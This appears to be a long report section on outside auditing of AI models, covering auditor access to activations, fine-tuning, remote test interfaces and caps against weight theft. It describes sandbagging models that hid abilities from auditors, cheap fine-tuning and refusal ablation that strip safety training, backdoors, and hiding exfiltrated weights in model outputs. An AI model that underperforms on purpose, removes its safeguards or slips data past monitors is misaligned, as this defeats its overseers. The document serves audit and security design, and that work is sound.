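Rounding also makes it harder to recover a model's weights from its activations. Activations tend to vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If they vary by 100 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, rounding to the nearest 0.1 erases the small variation, along with the information it carried about the weights that act on it. A developer can deliberately round more coarsely, but this also hides weak signals from a probe.

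The last obstacle is volume. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At the same precision, its activations for one token take up about 16 kilobytes at one layer (8,192 numbers) and 1.3 megabytes across all 80 layers. An auditor who exported every layer for about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would take away as much data as the weights contain. That wouldn't guarantee that the auditor could copy the model, but the size of the weights would no longer protect them.

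Most audits need far less. The activation-reading tools in *AuditBench* worked from 50 prompts. At 100 tokens per prompt, the activations from a single layer take up 82 megabytes, or about 0.06% of the size of the weights. Even a crude copy of the model with 4 bits per weight would take up 35 gigabytes, more than 400 times as much. Charnock and colleagues name weight theft among the risks of deeper access but don't measure it. Counting the data exported gives a developer a rough ceiling on how much it could reveal about the weights. The ceiling applies to an auditor's combined exports, so the developer has to track the total across the whole audit.

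## Fine-tuning and other changes to the model

Auditors can use activations to study the model as it is now. But a thief who had the weights would soon change them, and many customers with a fine-tuning account would change their copy of the model. Auditors therefore also ask to change the model themselves and test the result.

Auditors fine-tune a model in the hope of finding abilities that prompting misses. A model may know how to solve a problem and still do badly on it because it misreads the format, refuses, or underperforms on purpose. If training on a handful of worked examples lifts a model's score on a chemistry test from 20% to 60%, the model probably had most of the ability already, because so few examples can't teach much chemistry.

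Auditors also want to know what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, which anyone can download. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. OpenAI then trained this version on biology and on hacking exercises to estimate the worst that a capable misuser could do with it.

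Auditors can also use training to test a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, a practice called unlearning. A model that does no better than chance on biology questions may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but not use it. A little training can restore its performance only if the knowledge is still there.

### From examples to a repeated test

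The auditor first tests the unchanged model, because a score after training means little without one from before. Then the auditor collects examples, each a prompt with the answer the model should have given. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(next token of the wanted answer)

Afterwards the auditor repeats the test on the changed copy.

Training doesn't have to touch the original weights. Fine-tuning services typically train a small adapter instead, using a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where the model multiplies an input x by a table of weights W, the adapter adds a second product:

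h = W x + B A x

W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B. In a model that is 8,192 numbers wide, a square W holds about 67 million weights. If A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, together they hold 262,144 weights, about 0.4% as many. The modified copy is therefore the original model plus a small file, and removing the file restores the original.

The difference between the two scores can overstate how much the model learned. Training usually passes over the examples many times, and the auditor can keep the version of the model that scored best. If each score comes from 100 questions and the true accuracy is 50%, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points either way. The best of ten independent scores would be about 8 points too high on average, so a model that had learned nothing would seem to improve. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the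 version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

Training can also damage the model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to score as high as possible on their measure of harmfulness, without trying to preserve its other abilities. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may not be much help to a criminal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of tuned models that produced incoherent text, which automated graders did not judge reliably for safety. An auditor should therefore measure general ability alongside harmfulness. Hossain and colleagues counted a change as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on the general test.

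### What one worked example brought out

In the British game in which auditors looked for sandbaggers, Taylor and colleagues let the auditors train the models during a second phase of 80 person-hours. For each test, the auditors trained the model on a single transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solved a problem that the audited model had struggled with. They hoped that one example would get a sandbagger to show its full ability without teaching an honest model much.

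Fine-tuning worked well on one of the two sandbaggers, Cedar. Cedar always scored higher after training than it did with its password, and the auditors confidently accused it of sandbagging. The other sandbagger, Oak, held back only on a set of hacking puzzles. The auditors ran out of time to set up training for tasks that involve tools, so they cleared Oak. After the game, the researchers found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 points.

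The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35 can't have been ability that Oak was withholding. Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a weaker model that the auditors knew to be honest gained 10 on a reasoning test. The improvement after training is really a sum:

gain = ability withheld on purpose + ability that the training taught or made easier to show

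An auditor measuring what the model can do can count both the ability it was hiding and the ability the training added, because a thief would get both. To find out whether the model hid something, the auditor needs to measure the hidden ability alone, and the game offered no reliable way to separate the two. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but are more cautious about using it for detection.

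The training example has to come from the task being tested. Training Oak on a reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but did not improve its score on the hacking puzzles. Training the models not to refuse cut their refusal rates to nearly zero, but their scores on most tests fell.

The example also has to be correct, which may become a problem with frontier models. The two sandbaggers in the game were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so the auditors could use solutions from a stronger model. Auditors of the strongest model available would need experts to write the solutions, or they would have to reward the model for finding correct solutions itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Rewarding the model this way requires an interface that accepts more than a file of examples.

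Taylor and colleagues point out that models a red team has password-locked to sandbag may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. The same doubt applies to most research on this question, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of bringing out hidden abilities. It found that prompting and fine-tuning could work but that steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, failed. It recommended fine-tuning.

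*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) disputes part of that conclusion. Steering with a more selective way of changing activations did as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models, the largest with 32 billion weights. Its success on programming tasks was narrower, covering three models specialised in code. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a similar gain from changing selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The change had little effect on accuracy when models answered honestly, which would help with the false alarms if the result also holds for models that nobody has deliberately locked.

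Steering is attractive to a developer worried about security because it changes the model only while the model processes a particular input and leaves no trained copy afterwards.

A cruder alternative is to add random noise to the weights and see whether the model improves. Noise may disrupt a sandbagging model's tendency to underperform before it disrupts the underlying ability. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game. On tests where the models sandbagged, the best noisy version scored on average 9% higher than the original in relative terms, compared with 4% on tests where they didn't. The results varied too much from case to case to establish that a model was sandbagging.

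### Tampering as a stress test

Che, Casper and colleagues (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025) asked whether the results of attacks that change a model can also predict how it will do under attacks that leave it unchanged. If so, fine-tuning would be useful for auditing a closed model, even if the public can only send it text.

Researchers used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions from each method at different points in training and added one version that others had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried eleven attacks on each model. Five searched for a prompt that would bring the knowledge back, and the other six were tampering attacks, which changed the model's activations or weights.

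To compare the unlearning methods, they gave each a score:

score = (drop in biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (drop in biology accuracy that would leave only guessing)

The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly, 45 points more than the 25% expected from guessing. A method called representation rerouting reduced accuracy by 44 points, to 26%, and general ability by about one point. It therefore scored (44 − 1) / 45, or 0.96, where a perfect method would score 1.

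The table gives biology accuracy in percent for the original model and four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | Before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
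| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

An auditor who could only send prompts to the model with representation rerouting would have seen its accuracy rise from 26% to 28% and concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though fine-tuning could recover nearly all of it. The last method made the knowledge much harder to recover, but it damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

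The attacks probably did not teach the models biology again, even though some of the training material consisted of biology papers. With six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights raised accuracy by more than 25 points, which seems far too much to learn from one batch of text.

Che and colleagues found that, on 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. As a harder test, AISI contributed an attack that most of the team knew nothing about, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. An auditor who treated the fine-tuned score as an upper limit would therefore have been wrong about five models, or 8%.

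The strong fine-tuning attacks gave an upper limit, but they brought back the knowledge in nearly every model, so their results didn't show which models would be most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Milder changes, such as fine-tuning on harmless text or pruning (setting some weights to zero), predicted this better. Adding tampering results to the prompt results also improved predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would succeed. When the calculation used four attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

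All 65 models came from one small model, and versions saved from the same training run resemble one another, so the study has fewer than 65 independent cases. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether its success predicted theirs.

A developer might also object that nobody outside the company can fine-tune its closed model, so the result describes an attack that won't happen. Che and colleagues answer that engineers test structures under greater loads than they expect. That reasoning seems right when the result is reassuring, because if a model can't do something dangerous even after a skilled auditor has trained it, prompts are unlikely to make it do so. A worrying result is harder to interpret for a closed model, because it doesn't show how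 close a real jailbreak would come to producing the same behavior.

There is also a case for letting outsiders do this testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of methods meant to make models resist fine-tuning. Their inventors often report that the methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other researchers attack them, even the best fail after several hundred steps.

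### The same training removes refusals

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat extensively to refuse harmful requests before releasing it in 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid this training by fine-tuning the model with one GPU and less than $200. On their set of 783 harmful requests, the original 70B model refused 744 and the fine-tuned version refused 5. The fine-tuned version scored 63% on a general knowledge test, compared with 62% for the original, so they had removed the refusals without making the model less capable.

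That result and the model it concerns are old, but later work has widely confirmed it. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models of up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless or refused) to 1 (specific and convincing). All 21 models scored at least 0.74 under at least one attack while keeping their general ability. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were no more resistant. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ten harmful training examples were enough to sharply reduce refusals in models of up to 14 billion weights.

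Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to give harmful answers. So an auditor who trains a model on chemistry solutions, only to test its ability in chemistry, may end up with a copy that also refuses less. If that copy then helps with weapons, the auditor can't tell how much of the help comes from lost refusals and how much from improved chemistry without comparing it with a helpful-only version supplied by the developer.

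Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. Che and colleagues note that in 2023 Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 with as few as ten examples, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and without access to the weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini still refused most harmful requests after training on ordinary instructions, but its answers to the others included a death threat and sexual insults, which the original model had not produced. A test that only counts refusals would have missed this change.

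### What a fine-tuning interface lets through

These results matter to auditors because commercial fine-tuning services are the most obvious template for auditor access. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) describes how customers can change a closed model by submitting data, without access to its weights. The service trains an adapter on this data after the developer finishes its safety training. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that the developer doesn't repeat the safety training afterwards and assumes that the model's refusals will persist.

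Providers try to check that assumption. Microsoft screens the training data when a customer imports it and stops the job if it finds, for example, content about violence or self-harm. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model to look for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs such checks on all fine-tuned models. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) adds a third measure, moderation of the fine-tuned model while people use it. Researchers have shown that checks like these miss some harmful training jobs.

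These checks can block an auditor's work. Estimating the worst case may require training data that the filter rejects, and a copy that gives harmful answers is a finding for the auditor, but a commercial service would block it. An auditor therefore needs exemptions from both checks, and the developer has to rely on other parts of the design, which the table compares.

| Design choice | What it prevents | What still gets through |
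|---|---|---|
| Screening of training data | Openly harmful training | Ordinary data that weakens refusals by accident; it also blocks some legitimate audits |
| A fixed loss instead of one the auditor writes | Training whose purpose the data don't reveal | Most training on worked examples |
| Adapter kept on the developer's server | Copying the trained part; use after the account closes | Any use through the account while it is open |
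| Tests before the user gets the copy | Release of a copy that is plainly harmful | Harmful behaviour outside the test questions |
| Deletion after the audit | Later use by a thief or a former auditor | Answers that somebody has already saved |

Custom loss functions need the most thought. With a fixed loss, the examples largely determine what the model will learn, so a person can read them and form an opinion. If the auditor writes the loss, the developer has to review the code as well. A loss that can use the model's activations can also leak information about them if the interface reports its value after each step. A developer could count those values towards the same limit as other exports, or offer a menu of approved losses, such as one that rewards correct solutions to a test. A menu would cover experiments like OpenAI's with gpt-oss, but not a method that an auditor had just invented.

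Limiting the amount of fine-tuning data would not help much, because ten examples have been enough to do damage. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

Limits on the strength of the training might help more. Hossain and colleagues found that no defence in their study held against full-strength attacks. Against a weakened attack, with less training and mostly harmless data, one carefully adjusted defence cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, the same defence only cut it from 0.56 to 0.41, so the result is far from dependable. A company that runs the training on its own servers can set such limits, whereas a thief with the weights can train for as long as they like. Defences that are useless for a published model may therefore be worth having on a hosted one. They would also hinder an auditor trying to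 find the worst case.

Commercial fine-tuning services are shrinking. OpenAI opened its service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations have since trained hundreds of thousands of models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. After that, outside researchers will need a special arrangement to fine-tune OpenAI's models.

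Closing a public fine-tuning service also changes the marginal risk of an auditor's account. While any company can train the model through the public service, a thief gains little from the auditor's account beyond its exemptions from the checks. Once the service closes, the account may be one of the few ways left to change the model, and therefore a more attractive target.

### Who can reach the modified copy

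Once an auditor has trained a dangerous version of a model, someone has to keep it from being stolen or misused. After Lermen and colleagues trained such a version of Llama 2, they kept the weights private, followed standard security practice to protect them from theft, and withheld their training data and exact method. These steps could only limit direct misuse of their version, because anyone could attempt the same training on Meta's published weights.

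When a model's original weights are public, anyone who obtains a leaked adapter can recreate the modified model. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimated that an adapter of less than 100 megabytes would be enough to remove the safeguards from any copy of Llama 3. An adapter for a closed model is nearly useless without the original weights, but its tables have the same dimensions as the layers they attach to, so the file reveals the width that Carlini and colleagues had to work out from scores. It would also become usable if the original weights ever leaked. Auditors rarely need the file, so the simplest solution is to keep it on the developer's server.

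The auditor then reaches the copy through an account, and so can anyone who shares or takes over that account. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes how someone could fine-tune an open model for an ordinary purpose and, without noticing that it has lost its safeguards, offer it through an interface where a malicious user finds it. An auditing organisation could make the same mistake by connecting a tuned copy to an internal tool that all its staff use. To prevent this, the developer can limit access to each copy to named people and log every request.

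Fine-tuned copies also tend to outlive the work that produced them, and Hurel and colleagues list "Access Persistence" as a risk category. Under OpenAI's schedule, customers can by default keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo run until 23 October 2026, about three years after the fine-tuning service opened. That suits a company that has built a product on its copy, but an auditor's copy whose refusals have been removed should have an end date from the start.

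Deleting the adapter makes it harder for other people to check the audit. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same model important for repeating an evaluation independently. Keeping the training data and settings is only a partial substitute, because training involves chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* compared the harmfulness of five models tuned in nearly the same way because such models don't come out identical. Instead of deleting the adapter, a developer could close the auditor's account and keep the adapter in encrypted storage, to be opened only if someone disputes the findings, though the auditor would have to trust the developer not to lose it.

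### When other people use the changed model

All of this concerns a private copy, which causes harm only if someone uses it to do harm. If an auditor changes a model that other people use, the change can harm people who are only asking it ordinary questions. Hurel and colleagues call this category "Model Manipulation".

The worst case is a backdoor. An attacker with write access could, for example, train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer would be very unlikely to find the phrase by guessing.

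Searching for the behaviour instead of the phrase is more promising but not reliable. Oak in effect had a planted condition, since it underperformed on only one kind of test. The auditors missed it after 240 person-hours over both phases of the game, and probes that the researchers later trained specifically to detect sandbagging would have missed it too. Training on the right task exposed Oak at once, but a developer looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know which task to train on.

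The developer doesn't have to search for a concealed change if it never lets the change reach anyone else. It can give the auditor a separate copy and keep the model that customers use read-only. It can also record a cryptographic hash of the weights before the audit. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one weight would change it, so comparing hashes afterwards shows whether anyone has altered the public model. This check takes little compute and works however well an attacker has concealed the change.

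The hash only helps with a model that is supposed to stay the same, and an auditor's work can also reach the public model through legitimate changes. A developer might continue training from a checkpoint that an auditor has modified. It might save time by giving several auditors the same tuned copy, which would let a corrupt auditor distort the others' results. It might also reasonably add an auditor's examples of bad behaviour to its own training data. Starting again from the untouched weights removes the danger in the first two cases. In the third, someone at the company has to read the examples before training on them, as they would with data from any outside supplier.

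Changes to activations raise the same issue on a smaller scale. They vanish after each run, but a server often processes requests from many users together, and a software error could apply one auditor's changes to other users' answers. If a developer forbids fine-tuning but lets an auditor edit activations freely, the auditor, or a thief with the auditor's account, could also still turn off the model's refusals without changing its weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* describes "refusal ablation", which uses the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to suppress refusals without any training, and finds that it preserves the quality of answers better than fine-tuning does.

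## Interfaces that run the auditor's test without handing over the model

An auditor can train a probe without seeing the activations. Much the same is true of gradient searches, ablations and fine-tuning, where the auditor mainly wants to know how the model behaved. The developer can therefore keep the model on its own servers, run the tests the auditor sends in, and return the results.

Whether such an interface protects the model depends on what it can return. An accuracy figure is harmless, but an interface that returns whatever the auditor asks for can reveal all the weights, even if nobody copies the weights file.

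### One probe, from request to log entry

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's activations differ when it lies. The auditor has 2,000 short texts, half of them lies, and holds back 500 for testing. The model has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token.

1. On their own computer, the auditor writes a short program: run each text, take the activation at layer 40 for the last token, fit a probe on 1,500 texts, test it on the other 500 and return the number it got right. The software records these operations as a list but doesn't run them yet.
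2. The software sends the list to the developer's server with the texts and their labels.
3. The server checks that the account is valid, that it allows every operation on the list, and that the requested result fits within what the auditor may still take out.
4. The server runs the 2,000 texts through the model. It collects 2,000 activations of 16 kilobytes each, about 33 megabytes, and fits the probe's 8,193 numbers to 1,500 of them.
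5. The probe gets 437 of the 500 test texts right. The server returns the number 437 and deletes the activations.
6. The server logs the account, the version of the model, the operations, the texts and the result.

The auditor now knows the probe is right 87% of the time, but not which 63 texts it got wrong. They could all be texts with double negatives, which misled the probe in the British sandbagging game. To find out, the auditor can ask for the probe's score on each text and compare the scores with its own copy of the texts. The server can also store the fitted probe under a name, so the auditor can run it on new transcripts without having a copy of it.

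### Systems that already run tests this way

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented example, a pair of tools for studying open models. NNsight is a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service that runs NNsight programs on large models. NNsight turns a researcher's program into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the connections between them. Some connections copy a number out of the model's computation, and others write a number back in. NNsight sends the graph as plain data to NDIF, which passes it to all the machines that hold parts of the model. The researcher's computer then downloads only the values the program marked for saving.

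Running experiments remotely adds very little time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, which copies activations from one text into the model's processing of another. It took 2.4 seconds through NDIF and 2.0 seconds on the researchers' own machines, which first needed 44 seconds to load the model. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, which few university laboratories could run themselves, among the available models. The main delay is the queue. In a trial with up to 100 simultaneous users, the median waiting time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

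By comparison, Petals, an older system, spreads a model over many volunteers' computers and sends activations to the researcher, who edits them and sends them back. This was much slower in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests. With a closed model, it would also send out the data that the developer wants to keep in-house.

NDIF shows that running the test remotely is practical, but it never had to keep weights secret. Its users need authorisation for each model through Hugging Face, which also distributes the weights, so NDIF gives them little that they couldn't download. The NDIF project page lists the model's parameters among the things a program can access. Users work on a copy of the parameters, which stops one researcher from changing the model for others but wouldn't stop a user from stealing the weights.

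Two smaller features would also need changing for a closed model. NNsight first downloads an empty version of the model, which has the shape of every table of weights but none of the numbers, so that researchers can catch errors before sending anything. This reveals the architecture. One of the paper's sample programs also fits a linear map that predicts a layer's output from the previous layer's output, then returns the whole map. This is harmless with an open model like Llama, but with a closed model it would give the auditor a rough linear copy of a layer.

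Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets the company's researchers attach any code they like to a large model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this makes it unsafe for researchers to share one running model, so each needs their own, which is expensive. An employer may accept this for its own staff, but it is a poor way to give outsiders access.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) had the opposite priorities. In this study, GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in small medical models. It could send code to a tool, and the code could get predictions from the medical model but couldn't reach the weights, any files or the network. Each call could run for up to 60 seconds and return up to 20,000 characters. When a call failed, the tool returned only the end of the error message, because a full one might have shown how the researchers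 had added the flaw. They call the tool "a guard and not a security boundary", so they also kept a record of every call and read those whose code had tried to look inside the model. The output limit would be strict for a frontier model but not for a small one, because 20,000 characters hold about 2,000 ten-digit numbers and a small network may have only a few thousand weights.

Closed developers have offered parts of such an interface. A commercial fine-tuning service, for example, runs the customer's training job on the provider's servers and keeps the resulting model there. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, which doesn't let evaluators look inside the model, as typical of current outside evaluations. Bucknall and Trager recommended "research APIs" in 2023 but left activations and weights out of their list of features because they thought the internals too sensitive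 and the methods for studying them too immature. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that commercial developers could adopt their design and still protect their weights. That seems plausible, but a closed developer would have to add most of the protection.

### How much a result can carry

A developer can put an upper limit on what any result reveals by counting its possible values. A result with N possible values carries at most

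log₂ N bits

The number of correct answers out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries up to about 9 bits. A separate pass or fail mark for each item carries up to 500 bits. The table gives the same calculation for other results from the model above, assuming that its weights take up 1 terabyte (TB) and each number takes up 2 bytes.

| What the server returns | Ceiling | How many would equal 1 TB |
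|---|---|---|
| Number of passes on 500 items | 9 bits | About 890 billion |
| Pass or fail mark for each of 500 items | 500 bits | 16 billion |
| Probe score for each of 500 items | 1 kilobyte | 1 billion |
| The fitted probe, or one activation from one layer | 16 kilobytes | 61 million |
| All activations for one token | 1.3 megabytes | About 760,000 |
| A linear map from one layer to the next | 134 megabytes | About 7,500 |
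| The gradient for every weight | 1 TB | 1 |

An auditor who saves every activation reaches the total in the fifth row after 760 documents of 1,000 tokens each, but summaries of the same documents could fit into a few kilobytes.

### Why the ceiling is not a measurement

Most results provide much less information than they could. If the auditor already expected between 422 and 452 correct answers, a range of 31 values, learning the exact number provides about 5 bits instead of the maximum of 9. Activations are also highly repetitive, because similar words produce similar numbers, and most of the information in an activation is about the text, not the weights.

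In other ways, counting bits makes a result look safer than it is, because it treats all bits as equally valuable. A 20-token string that makes the model ignore its safety training takes about 330 bits, fewer than a list of 500 pass-or-fail results, but is worth far more to a criminal. The model's width, another small secret, fits into 14 bits. A cap on the number of bits guards against copying the weights but does almost nothing to protect secrets this small.

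A thief may also need much less than the full weights file. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed open models much further than anyone does for ordinary use, accepting that a thief would have to repair the damage with further training. They made Qwen2-1.5B about 14 times smaller, going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, about what guessing would give, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

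It is less clear how well larger models compress. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, though it got much less repair training. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3 70B could shrink 160 times, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights resemble the originals and did not test the resulting model. A cautious developer would still set its limits based on the size of a compressed copy. For the 1 TB model, that would be 72 GB if the Qwen2-1.5B result carries over, or about 6 GB if the Llama figure does.

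### Why free code with free output is a copy

If an auditor's program runs alongside the model with no limits on what it can do or return, it can read the weights like any other data and send them out in what looks like a test result. At one gigabit per second, sending 1 TB takes a little over two hours.

Forbidding programs to read the weights directly doesn't keep the weights secret if the output is unrestricted, because a program can still export a layer's inputs and outputs, and the auditor can use those to solve for the layer's weights.

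When the server counts the correct answers, the 9 bits describe a test, and the weights influence them only indirectly. When the auditor's code does the counting, a reported count of 437 may instead be nine bits copied from the weights file. The code can also compress the weights first and choose the most useful part to send. So with free code, a developer should assume that every result leaks as much as its ceiling allows.

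Developers can therefore let auditors run any code they write but return very small results, or limit them to a fixed set of operations and return richer results. At 9 bits per request, even a program written to steal the model would need tens of billions of requests to extract the 72-gigabyte copy. A developer who allows both unrestricted code and large results makes it possible for the auditor to copy the model.

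### Fixed menu or free code

The strictest interfaces offer a fixed menu of operations, such as "fit a probe at a chosen layer and return its accuracy" or "set this component to zero and return the change in the score". The developer can study each operation in advance, but the auditor can't use any method that isn't on the menu. An auditor looking for something nobody has thought of is most likely to need an unlisted method. For example, a menu written in 2024 would not have included a natural language autoencoder, the tool that found unspoken test awareness in 2026.

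A menu of allowed queries fails when a harmless-looking query has an extreme case that exposes protected data. An auditor may reasonably ask for the average activation over a set of texts, but if the set contains only one text, the average is that text's activation. Requiring at least 100 texts prevents this, but an auditor who gets the average over 500 texts and then over 499 of them can still calculate the missing text's activation from the two averages. Statistical offices face the same problem when they publish totals for small towns.

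NNsight's graphs lie in the middle. They cover all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, and can express training loops and changes to the weights. The server can inspect a graph before running it, which is much harder with arbitrary code. But someone could also write a graph that steals the model, so the server has to check what the graph returns as well as which operations it uses.

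Interfaces that let auditors run arbitrary code also need to isolate that code. NVIDIA, writing about AI-generated code, warns that attackers can keep finding inputs that get past a filter, and calls isolating the code while it runs the only reliable boundary. Servers that accept no code can also be compromised. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes critical flaws in widely used software for running models, including software from Meta and NVIDIA, that let outsiders run their own code on the server. The flaws came from unsafe handling of incoming data and spread because developers copied code between projects. An audit interface adds new incoming data to a machine that holds the weights, so it's safer to run it on separate servers from those that serve customers. Bucknall and Trager also suggested separate servers, partly because the security measures would slow down the commercial service.

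OpenMined, an organisation that Bucknall and Trager cite, proposed that auditors write their code against a mock version of the system, after which the code runs remotely on the real one. The developer's engineers could read the code before it runs, so no outsider's code would run unseen. This allows almost any method, but auditors must wait for a reviewer each time they try a new idea, which is a problem for an auditor who has only a few weeks. Reviewers can also miss things, especially in long programs.

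### Rounding and noise

Rounding a test result loses nothing useful to the auditor when the discarded digits were mostly chance. With 500 test texts, an accuracy of 87% is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the interface can return it to the nearest whole percent. However, this rounding reduces the information released by only about 2 bits.

Rounding is more useful against the trick with the two averages. If the server rounds each average to the nearest 0.1, every average may be off by up to 0.05. The thief has to multiply the averages by 500 and 499 before subtracting them, so the error in the result can be as much as 50. If typical activations are around 1, that error is too large for the thief to recover the missing text's activation. The same rounding may also erase a weak signal the auditor was looking for.

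Random noise works in a similar way but fails more easily. If the server adds fresh noise with a typical size of 5 points to each accuracy figure, someone who repeats the request 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise to about half a point. The server can give the same noisy answer to identical requests, but a slightly reworded request still gets fresh noise. The noise also means that an honest auditor needs more tests to see a real difference, and may struggle to convince others with figures that the developer has deliberately blurred.

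### Output caps

Capping the total data an auditor can take out does the most to protect the weights. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed a cap for all of a developer's servers. If the servers can't send out more data than customers need, a thief can't remove the weights quickly, even with full control of the machines. The main difficulty, which the post acknowledges, is that a leading developer's normal traffic may be comparable in size to the weights, so the cap might slow a thief by weeks rather than decades.

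An audit produces far less output than a commercial service, so its cap can be much tighter. Suppose an audit may export 1 gigabyte in total. That is enough for a million sets of 500 probe scores, or for about 61,000 activations from one layer. It is 0.1% of the 1-terabyte file and 1.4% of the 72-gigabyte copy, but about 16% of a copy compressed 160 times. If compression that strong worked on frontier models, this cap would be too loose, even though nobody would call it generous today.

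The cap most restricts auditors who don't know what they are looking for. An auditor who wants to browse activations from thousands of conversations will reach it long before one who tests a single hypothesis. The developer could allow this browsing in what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean room, an isolated environment where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of a leak. The auditor could then look at as many activations as they like and take away only notes and summary figures.

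Caps limit deliberate exports, but someone who has taken over the server could hide extra data in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence in which a separate trusted machine recomputes each answer from the same model, prompt and random numbers. An honest server should have chosen nearly the same tokens, so hidden data shows up as unlikely choices. By the paper's calculations for an open model with 30 billion weights, this leaves less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hiding data, so stealing 1 TB would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

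This check doesn't help with results that reveal the weights by design, as Rinberg and colleagues point out. If an auditor asks for activations, the trusted machine will confirm that they are correct, but a thief wants correct activations too. An audit interface therefore needs both the check, to guard against a compromised server, and the cap, to guard against its own users.

### Pooling and logs

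A cap on each account achieves little if one person controls many accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate how long a theft through a public service would take:

days = (size of the weights × compression) / (output per account per day × accounts × share of the output that can hide data)

The paper's example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights, compressed 32 times, which is more than the paper showed a model can withstand without real damage. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, a tenth of which can hide data. Stealing the model through a single account would take about 100,000 years. With 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, it would take about 190 days. If each account also received one image a day, it would take less than four days.

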